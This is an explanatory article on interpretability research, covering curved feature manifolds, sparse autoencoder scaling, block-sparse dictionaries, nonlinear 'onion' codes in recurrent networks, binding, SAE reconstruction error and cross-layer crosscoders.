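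Negative couplings can be misleading, because latents for unrelated words also exclude each other when each responds to a single token. The researchers therefore also check whether a group's values vary mainly along a few dimensions, as they should on a manifold. The method requires a lot of computation, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that respond to parts of several manifolds make the pattern harder to detect.

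### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, does this. The paper is the most complete account so far of a language model computing with a curved feature.

Predicting line breaks is harder for a model than it looks to a person, because the model receives tokens that don't show their own length. In one of the researchers' prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" would not. To predict a line break correctly, the model needs the number of characters since the last break (the character count), the line width and the length of the next word.

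Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers with one shared set of latents. Ten latents tracked the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Latents for higher counts had wider ranges, and for most counts, two latents were active.

This pattern suggested a curve. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance between the averages. In those six dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve. The ten latents reconstruct it closely, with slight kinks at the latents' own directions, much as short segments approximate a smooth curve. This is tiling by Bhalla and colleagues' definitions, because there are more latents than dimensions and each latent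 covers only one stretch of the curve.

Interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Deleting these six dimensions worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the activation's component in those dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

A linear probe could have missed the curve, because a single direction explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count. An inventory with one entry for "character count" would therefore look adequate. The curve's extra dimensions matter because the model then compares the count with the line width.

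An attention head compares the count i with the width w by computing a query from the activation at the current token and a key at the last line break. The larger the dot product of the two, the more the head attends to the line break. If the count and the width were each a number along one direction, their dot product would be proportional to i × w, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where the line is nearly full.

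On a curve, the head can rotate one quantity relative to the other. In the simplest case, a circle, the dot product after the rotation is

cos(θ(i + ε) − θ(w))

where θ converts a number into an angle and ε is the amount of the rotation in characters. The score is highest when i + ε = w, which means that ε characters remain, and the same head works for every line width. In Haiku's residual stream, directions for the count and the width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's rotation, the similarity is close to 1 where the count is slightly below the width.

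One such head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output can be the same on both sides of its peak. For example, one head in Haiku gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and their summed output lies on a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values. In the last step, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary scored a random position before a line break higher than a random other position 91 per cent of the time.

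Many attention heads produce the curve together. In the model's first layer, each relevant head writes roughly along a single line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. Five of these heads together explain 93 per cent of the variance in the count, and 11 heads across the first two layers explain 97 per cent. An inventory of directions at one site would list the curve without showing how the heads' outputs combine to form it.

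The shape of the curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinguishable. The model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. Along a single line, neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart unless the activations for high counts were very long. A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with activations of similar length, but some distant counts interfere with each other. As one moves away from a given count, the similarity to it falls below zero and then rises above zero again, an effect Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ringing also undermines grouping these latents by the similarity of their directions.

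### What the latents showed and what they hid

This case supports dictionaries of directions more than one might expect from the word "tiling". Gurnee and colleagues first made little progress finding the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, because they did not know which quantities to look for. They had not separated the line width from the character count, and did not expect to find the width only at line breaks. They identified the right quantities by using the latents, and they consider the description in terms of latents true and, apart from reconstruction error, complete.

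A description in latents is also needlessly complicated. It represents the comparison between character count and line width as a large table of interactions between two families of latents, while a description in curves needs only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the difference a "complexity tax". They removed it by working out the curve by hand, which was possible because the character count is a known quantity that they could vary. They expect this to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise.

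Reading the entries one at a time would not have been enough either. The researchers saw dozens of latents related to line breaks, but could not distinguish them by looking at the texts that activated them most. They found the differences only by running the latents on artificial text with controlled line widths. This precedent is discouraging for anyone checking an inventory for dangerous features, because they would need to know which variable to control.

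The mechanism did lead to a successful prediction. The heads that attend to the last line break also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and those with strong effects mostly resembled code or delimiters.

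### When more latents do not mean more features

Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had no latent for many London boroughs that the model could name. Manifolds could make training a larger dictionary a much less effective way to fill such gaps. If the loss keeps falling as training divides common curves into smaller pieces, the additional latents may go to those curves instead of to rare features.

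Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ and has nᵢ latents, the total loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it is active. Training amounts to dividing a fixed number of latents, N, between the features so as to make this sum small.

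If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent is enough for each and a second brings no benefit. The best dictionary then covers the N most common features. For a manifold, further latents keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues suppose that it falls as n^(−β), and that the frequency of features falls as i^(−(1+α)), where i is the feature's rank from most to least common. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

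- If β is larger than α, the loss on each manifold falls quickly, and the number of features covered grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, the number of features covered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary a thousand times larger would cover only about 250 times as many features. A single manifold can take up most of the dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as latents were added, and all other features were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

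The circle suggests which manifolds could do this. With one latent active at a time, doubling the number of latents divides the average error by about four, so β is 2. On a surface with D coordinates, halving the spacing between latents takes 2^D times as many latents, so β is about 2/D. If α is 0.5, as in the simulation, β is smaller than α only when D is greater than 4. By this rough estimate, weekdays and character counts are harmless, but features with more than four coordinates could cause the problem.

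Michaud and colleagues do not know the values of α and β for real models, and they leave open whether SAEs scale in this way in practice. In their most reassuring result, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, as well as in direction. These SAEs did not tile the manifold, and their loss levelled off with few latents. Real features may well vary in length too. The activations for each weekday, for instance, lie at varying distances along a ray.

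A calculation suggests why length matters. The SAEs in this experiment used a ReLU, so each latent is active when a projection exceeds a fixed threshold. A point of length 0.5 that lies exactly along the latent's direction has a projection of 0.5, while a point of length 2 that lies 60 degrees away has a projection of 1. If the threshold is low enough for the first point to activate the latent, the second point activates it too, so the latent cannot respond only to a narrow range of angles. A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the largest activations, so it can select by angle whatever the length. In Bhalla and colleagues' plots, TopK SAEs divide the weekday space by angle. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to TopK SAEs.

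### Feature splitting

Researchers had already noticed that a latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, which they call feature splitting. This could happen for at least two reasons. A latent for dogs might split into latents for breeds because the model represents the breeds separately. A latent for one stretch of a curve might instead split because the larger dictionary has enough latents to give each one a shorter stretch. In the second case, the new latents reflect the size of the dictionary, and splitting could continue indefinitely as the dictionary grows.

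The character count gives some evidence against endless splitting. Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and found that the latents in each covered similar ranges of the count. They argue that the division is in some sense canonical, and suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern, since a count cannot go below zero. That explanation would not apply to a circle, which has no starting point.

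They did find another kind of splitting. Three latents were active over roughly the same range of counts, but one responded at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly when the line was nearly full. One could describe the three as separate features or as pieces of a surface with two coordinates, the count and the width, and the latents alone are not enough to determine which description is right.

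Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if a model's features are single directions, sufficiently large dictionaries with suitable sparsity should contain both the general feature and the specific ones. A general latent that disappears when it splits should therefore return in a still larger dictionary. They tested this on three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species) with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Every level of each hierarchy was easiest to recover in one of the two largest sizes, and some general features did fade and then return.

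This is good evidence that some splitting reflects real categories, because we would have no reason to expect that return if splitting only tiled curves more finely. But the hierarchies consist of named categories, where separate directions are most plausible, and the models tested were text-embedding models, so the results don't show what happens to continuous quantities in models that generate text.

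### Dictionaries with larger entries

If curves are the problem, an inventory could instead list points along each curve and reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of nearby points. Bhalla and colleagues show why this fails when several features are active at once: every point has to represent a particular combination of values. Representing a weekday and a season together takes 7 × 4 = 28 points, while listing days and seasons separately takes only 7 + 4 = 11. Adding contributions avoids the multiplication, which is a strong argument for keeping the additive part of the linear representation hypothesis even if features are curved.

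A latent can also use products of projections. Bhalla and colleagues cite bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025 for finding manifolds. A bilinear function multiplies one projection of the activation h by another, and a sum of such products can respond to a whole curve. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of a circle centred on the origin, then (d₁·h)² + (d₂·h)² has the same value at every point on the circle. One number could therefore indicate that a text mentions a weekday, but not which one.

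In a block-sparse featurizer, each dictionary entry is a block of a few directions, commonly three, and the network calculates one value for each direction. It then keeps only the blocks whose lists of values have the greatest length, which is √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) for a block of three. The values in an active block can vary freely and can be negative. The length indicates whether the feature is present, and the individual values give its position on the curve.

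Because the ranking uses only the length, the choice of axes inside a block has no effect on which blocks are active. This removes the arbitrariness that made two axes poor entries for the weekday plane. *Structuring Sparsity* also derives the method from a statistical assumption. Suppose that each feature is either absent or equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in its own subspace. The most probable explanation of an activation is then the one that minimises

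½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty λ is larger for rarer features and does not apply to the individual values inside an active block. An ordinary SAE penalises every value, which is why it favours splitting a circle between latents.

On artificial mixtures of known curves and lines, three versions of the method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each feature's contribution. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered about 53 per cent, though comparing one latent with one block again gives the block an advantage.

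In Jerpelea and Ananthram's independent test, blocks recovered less, because they split features too. In each of ten training runs, a feature either fitted in one block, needed two, or could not be recovered even with eight. Every feature fitted in a single block in at least one run, so one block could represent any of them. Features still split when there were exactly as many blocks as features. When eight blocks could be active but only four features were present, every feature split.

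The two blocks usually take nearly perpendicular parts of the space the curve spans, whereas latents that tile a curve take different stretches of it. During training, both blocks begin to respond to the same feature at about the same time, and each then specialises in what the other misses. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a rule that allows only one of the overlapping blocks to be active on a given example. On the data with correlated features, this raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77 to 90 per cent.

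Choosing the block size is a separate difficulty. Reconstruction alone favours large blocks, so *Structuring Sparsity* chooses the size by minimum description length, which counts the information needed to state both the active blocks' values and the remaining error. By this measure, blocks described the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more compactly than single directions, and most features spanned two to four dimensions. A single size will still be wrong for many features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but all four of their selection rules failed. The plain rule selected large blocks too often because they tend to have longer lists of values. Correcting for the number of dimensions caused one-dimensional blocks to be selected too often instead.

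The strongest practical results come from vision. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, researchers had long known of neurons that each detect curved edges at one orientation. *Structuring Sparsity* found that these neurons all read from one continuous manifold of curves, so the new dictionary has a single entry for what had looked like separate features. The method also found manifolds for lighting and shadows in DINOv3, and others that can be used to steer the image generator SDXL.

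An important gap is language models, since the real models in both studies process or generate images. Even in these image models, a block is not always a complete feature. When Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from DINOv3 and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they found that most features were split among several blocks and had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect.

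## Information stored in nonlinear form

A circle or a helix still lies in a fixed subspace, so an inventory could list it as a larger entry. But a network can also store information that has no subspace of its own, and an inventory of directions or blocks would have no entry for it. The clearest example so far comes from small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

### One direction for three facts

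Suppose a network uses a single direction w to record three yes-or-no facts about a text. The first fact adds 4 to the projection onto w when it is true, the second adds 2, and the third adds 1. A projection of 5 means the first and third facts are true and the second is false. Each of the eight combinations gives a different number from 0 to 7, so no information is lost.

However, the second fact cannot be read from the projection with a single threshold, because it is true at 2, 3, 6 and 7 and false at 0, 1, 4 and 5. To read it, one has to check whether the projection is at least 4, subtract 4 if it is, and then check whether the result is at least 2. Nor can the second fact be changed on its own by swapping in a projection from another text, because the swap replaces all three facts at once.

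In Olah's terms, this code preserves addition but not scaling. The three contributions add up, but making the third fact four times as strong has the same effect as making the first one true. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction between representing features linearly and being able to access them linearly, and proves a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. The three facts are represented linearly, since the activation is a weighted sum of them, but they are not linearly accessible.

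Whether a representation counts as nonlinear also depends on which variable we look for. If the network represents a number from 0 to 7, the projection on w gives that number directly, and only its binary digits are nonlinear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the apparent nonlinearity came from looking for the wrong variable. In 2023, Nanda and others trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from sequences of moves. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. Colour is a nonlinear function of a piece's owner and whose turn it is, because a black piece belongs to the player about to move on Black's turns and to the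 opponent on White's.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Lee and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features are directions, from a strong version, in which all features are. The weak version is almost impossible to refute. A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides one.

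A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single state vector. The researchers used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which compute a gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the state. The gate determines how much of the old value the new token replaces. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, receiving their own previous output at each step. The state vector therefore has to contain the whole sequence by the time the network finishes reading.

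The researchers trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest repeated 95 per cent of the test sequences exactly, and those with at least 128 numbers repeated nearly all of them. The researchers then tried three kinds of intervention on the state to find out how the networks stored the tokens.

The first assumed that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. The researchers optimised a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence. The second assumed that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. The third assumed that each token has the same direction at every position and that only its magnitude encodes its position. The table gives the percentage of interventions after which the network produced the expected sequence.

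| Assumption | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position given by magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The first test is harder than the others because it replaces about half of the positions at once. The second replaces only one token at a time, yet it also fails in the two smallest networks.

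The gates suggested the third assumption. In the largest network, each coordinate's gate closes sharply at some position, which reserves that coordinate for the tokens up to that point. In the 64-number network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. The state for the sequence a, b, c then looks like this:

h = E_a + 0.4E_b + 0.16E_c

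Here E_a is the vector for token a, and the factor 0.4 comes from a simplified model the researchers built to illustrate the idea. To repeat the sequence, the network first outputs the strongest token, a. When a comes back as the next input, the network subtracts E_a, which leaves b as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each output peels off a layer. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that later tokens cannot outweigh an earlier one, even if the later tokens are all identical. With 0.4, their combined strength is at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67, compared with 1 for the first token.

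The researchers learned a vector E for each token and a scale sⱼ for each position from examples. To change the token at position j, they added sⱼ(E_new − E_old) to the state. This worked 87 per cent of the time in the 64-number network. When they fixed the terms that make the scale vary with position instead of learning them, the success rate was 21 per cent.

A linear probe recovered the full sequence from a 64-number state in 1 per cent of cases, and an MLP, which is nonlinear, did so in 4 per cent. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time reached 97 per cent. To recover the sequence reliably, a probe therefore needed the right decoding procedure as well as more flexibility.

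Small size alone does not produce this code. The researchers also trained networks that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, so they could not peel off tokens this way. A linear probe recovered 89 per cent of sequences from these networks' 64-number states. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks able to peel off tokens use the onion because it needs fewer directions. The onion needs 30, while a separate direction for every token at every position would take 30 × 9 = 270.

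An inventory of such a state could look complete and still be misleading. A dictionary with one direction for each of the 30 tokens would reconstruct the state well, using at most nine entries at a time. But a person inspecting it would naturally read each activation value as how strongly a token is present, when the value represents the token's position in the sequence.

### The search for onions in transformers

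Lee and colleagues' September 2026 survey lists this representation only in a GRU, with no example in a transformer. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn it, because language models have to fit very many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that it suits only information that the network uses in a fixed order. It is also less useful in transformers because attention can read earlier positions, so no single vector has to hold the whole sequence.

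Layer normalisation does not always destroy information stored in magnitudes. Most transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention or MLP part uses it, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions this as a possible reason for features to be directions. Rescaling would destroy the code for the three facts if the activation contained nothing else, because 3w and 5w would become the same vector. But it would leave the onion intact because it preserves the ratios between the tokens' contributions, and the peeling probe still works even though it normalises its input at every step.

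The closest evidence from transformers concerns the length of the whole activation vector. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that direction mainly governs where attention goes, while length carries information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Unlike an onion representation, this does not store several items at different scales. The paper calls the idea a working hypothesis and limits it to models with standard layer normalisation.

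### Which attribute belongs to which object

Transformers must also record which attribute goes with which object, a task called binding, and a plain sum of features cannot do this. If an activation adds up "red", "cube", "blue" and "ball", it is the same for a red cube beside a blue ball as for a blue cube beside a red ball. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways a network could perform binding and consider how each would affect a dictionary. They call their arguments conjectural, and many of the arguments concern idealised settings.

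The simplest method gives each object its own set of directions. If x is the sum of the first object's features and y the sum of the second's, the network can store

r = x + Ay

where the matrix A moves the second object's features to new directions. "Cube" then has direction v when it describes the first object and Av when it describes the second. Everything remains linear, but an SAE trained on such activations would probably find two latents for every feature. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Attention could easily create them, because it adds transformed information from earlier tokens to the current one.

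Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for steering. Suppose a layer adds to each token a copy of the previous token's information, transformed by a matrix A, so that the current token's toxicity lies along v and the previous token's along Av. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, often a harmless function word, might learn Av and classify prompts well. But if the model's next word depends mostly on the current token's toxicity, subtracting Av will have little effect. The best steering direction would be some weighted sum of v and Av, and finding the weights would take experiments. Someone who traced the effects of only one toxicity latent in an inventory could therefore miss the other copy.

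Wattenberg and Viégas suggest testing for echo features by looking for a single matrix that maps many latents to their apparent duplicates. If one exists, it would also help organise the inventory.

A second method multiplies features instead of adding them. The network stores a combination for each pair, with a strength equal to the product of the two features' strengths, so 1,000 features can produce up to a million pairs. A dictionary might then have unconnected entries for "red cube" and "red ball", and no entry for pairs that are rare in the training text. Wattenberg and Viégas see something similar in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, whose dictionary has separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. But ordinary feature splitting could produce the same result, and they describe a search for such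 products in CLIP as largely negative.

The third method binds items with arbitrary tags. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023 that some language models seem to do this. In a text about a red cube and a blue ball, the activations at "red" and "cube" have similar vectors in a special subspace, and those at "blue" and "ball" share a different vector. Only the similarity matters, so the tags could be effectively random and differ from one text to the next. An attention head can compare two tags with a dot product, but an SAE processes one position at a time, so its input doesn't include the relation between two positions. It might learn latents for the tags themselves, but those latents would have no fixed meaning to label.

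### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

If language models store much information in nonlinear form, some of it might turn up in the part of the activation that dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each activation h and reconstruction ĥ, they fitted a matrix B to predict the error from the activation:

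h − ĥ ≈ Bh

They call the part of the error that B predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error." When an SAE has no latent for a one-dimensional feature, that feature's contribution stays in the error, and a projection of h can approximately recover it. Missing linear features should therefore show up mainly as linear error.

Some of those missing features may be too rare for an SAE to learn. Olah noted in Anthropic's 2024 updates that a dictionary of 13 million latents covered some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. He inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features.

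B explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less error overall but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If that trend continues, making dictionaries larger will not remove the nonlinear error.

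An SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation, so its errors can be nonlinear even when the features are not. This remainder is therefore not a measure of nonlinear features. For example, when seven latents tile a circle and only one is active at a time, the error flips to the opposite side wherever the active latent changes, and the best matrix B explains only about 6 per cent of the error's variance. The other 94 per cent would count as nonlinear error, although the circle lies in a plane.

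Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error differs in kind from the linear error by training a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the direction expected if the nonlinear error contains fewer missing linear features, but they are small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the nonlinear error is not just noise with no effect on the model's predictions.

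Another test used squared length. If the features of h are nearly perpendicular and each is either off or at a fixed strength cᵢ, then fᵢ² = cᵢfᵢ, and

‖h‖² ≈ f₁² + f₂² + … = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of feature strengths, which a single projection of h can approximate. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly, which is encouraging for the linear representation hypothesis. It was clearly worse at predicting the squared length of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues conclude that this error probably does not consist of linear features the SAE has not yet learned.

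The researchers also tested whether the encoder was causing the error. They kept the dictionary's directions but used a slower search to choose the active latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is unlikely to be its main cause. However, the search could not have repaired errors caused by tiling, because it used the same directions and the same number of active latents.

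Reconstructions from SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. At least a small part of what one SAE misses is therefore related to latents in other SAEs.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why searching for nonlinearly stored information with more powerful tools than directions and rotations creates a new problem.

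They consider the kind of test that Feucht and colleagues ran on calendar sums. In this test, a researcher proposes an algorithm, uses distributed alignment search to match each of its variables to a part of the rotated activation, and checks the match by swapping that part between inputs. The logic of the test doesn't require a rotation. A researcher could instead apply any reversible function φ to the activation h, swap some coordinates of φ(h), and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

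Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, the test will succeed for any algorithm that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the network's layers in order.
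5. The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, because every input has its own activation, φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and put that value into a coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can produce an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the algorithm is in φ rather than in the network.

Experiments confirmed that this problem occurs in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben arrived, and Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is Ana. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a small reversible neural network as φ. The swaps worked 100 per cent of the time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.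 When φ was a rotation instead, swaps in the largest model came close to perfect only after full training, and their success rate rose with the model's accuracy.

Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. This has some basis, since the next layer can read linearly stored information in one step. The restriction also limits the investigator, because a linear map is less able to implement the algorithm itself. This protection is incomplete, though, as Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes did better on the swaps than the network did on the task.

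The nonlinear map φ failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so it had learned something about the particular names instead of a general rule. The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that it could be learned from limited data or that it would generalise.

The onion result holds up fairly well against this objection. For a 64-number state, the nonlinear intervention had about 2,200 adjustable numbers, made up of a vector for each of the 30 tokens and four vectors for the scales. The linear intervention that failed used a rotation of 64 dimensions, which has 2,016 degrees of freedom, so the nonlinear one was hardly more flexible. The gradual closing of the gates is independent evidence for the result. However, the same nonlinear intervention worked 94 per cent of the time in the largest network, which has a separate linear subspace for each position.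 Csordás and colleagues think the learned scales can imitate the way that network's gates close. The success of a nonlinear intervention is therefore weak evidence unless simpler ones fail, and trying it on untrained GRUs would be a useful control.

Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to balance the two. If researchers use only linear maps, they can't tell from a failed search whether the network lacks the information or stores it in nonlinear form. From linear probes and swaps alone, the 64-number GRU would have seemed not to store the sequence, even though it could repeat 97 per cent of sequences without a mistake.

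## Features spread across layers and what crosscoders show

An inventory that pools one SAE per layer can miss features that no single layer fully contains. It also lists the same feature once for each layer where it appears.

### Persistence, drift and joint writing

In the simplest case, one layer writes a feature to the residual stream, and it stays there unchanged. Each layer's SAE then learns its own latent for the feature, along the same direction. In a model with 18 layers, a feature present at every layer gets 18 entries in the inventory.

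A feature can also drift, staying in the residual stream but changing direction. An MLP can cause this by reading the feature along one direction and writing it back along another. The inventory still has 18 entries for it, but people can no longer find the duplicates by comparing directions.

Several layers can also write a feature jointly, so that no single layer's output identifies it. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 is active for French text and for mentions of dogs, and a neuron in layer 6 is active for French text and for computer code. Neither neuron alone identifies French, but when both are active, the text is either in French or contains both code and a mention of dogs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) calls this arrangement cross-layer superposition. It differs from ordinary superposition only in that the neurons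 belong to different layers.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that transformers could easily develop features spread across layers. Two neighbouring MLPs add their outputs to the same residual stream, so they act almost like two halves of one wider MLP, except that the second also receives the first's output. A model with 18 layers can divide a one-step computation between several of them.

In the example, the residual stream after layer 6 contains both parts, so an SAE trained there could still find the feature. Cross-layer superposition therefore mainly hides features from dictionaries trained on one MLP's output. In the residual stream, such a feature would appear to build up gradually. Nobody seems to know how many features a model could store this way. Shi and colleagues found no published limit on the number of features spread over several layers that is comparable to the limits for directions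 within one layer.

### One latent for many layers

A crosscoder avoids these duplicates by sharing its latents between layers. Let hˡ be the activation at layer l, for one token position. Each latent i has a single value, which the crosscoder computes from all L layers:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ¹·h¹ + eᵢ²·h² + … + eᵢᴸ·hᴸ + cᵢ)

Here eᵢˡ is the latent's encoder vector for layer l, and cᵢ is a learned offset. Each layer has its own decoder, which uses the same values:

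ĥˡ = bˡ + z₁d₁ˡ + z₂d₂ˡ + …

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that depends on the lengths (norms) of the decoder vectors:

loss = Σₗ ‖hˡ − ĥˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖ + … + ‖dᵢᴸ‖)

A crosscoder latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer, so it can represent a feature even if the feature's direction changes across layers. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and others, who fitted one dictionary to all layers at once. In that dictionary, two layers share a feature if they represent it along the same direction, whereas a crosscoder requires that the feature be active on the same inputs.

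The penalty includes the decoder norms because training could otherwise shrink all the values and lengthen all the decoder vectors, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. A latent with value z and a decoder norm of 1 in each of 18 layers adds 18λz to the loss, the same as 18 separate SAE latents with that value. Merging them therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, but it frees 17 latents for other features.

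One could instead treat all 18 decoder vectors as one long vector and use its norm, which would be √18, or about 4.2. If a latent writes to only one layer, with norm 1, adding a vector of norm 0.1 in another layer raises the sum of norms by 0.1 but raises the norm of the long vector by only 0.005. The sum therefore pushes weak contributions to zero and favours latents that write to few layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, partly to make the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs.

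For a feature that persists through 18 layers, a crosscoder needs one entry where separate dictionaries need 18. That entry still contains 18 decoder vectors, so the crosscoder reduces the number of items to interpret but not the amount of data to store. It also simplifies the relations between entries. In an example by Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into another feature that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, and most of the arrows between them only show a feature causing itself in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents and two arrows.

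### The first crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer in an 18-layer transformer and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. When both approaches had the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, so the layers must share a good deal of structure.

Crosscoders did worse than SAEs for a given amount of computation. Training a crosscoder with a million latents takes about as much computation as training 18 SAEs with a million latents each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

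The crosscoder's advantage was largest when the researchers counted active latents across the whole model. They counted each active crosscoder latent once, however many layers it wrote to, but added up the active latents of all 18 SAEs. By this count, the crosscoder needed far fewer active latents for the same reconstruction error. This method clearly favors the crosscoder, but it is reasonable for an inventory, where the aim is to avoid interpreting the same feature 18 times.

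The researchers plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents across layers. Most latents peaked in one layer. The norm sometimes fell off suddenly on either side of the peak, but more often it fell gradually, and many latents had substantial norms in most or all layers. The researchers found further evidence of this spread when they restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved fairly steadily, without levelling off early.

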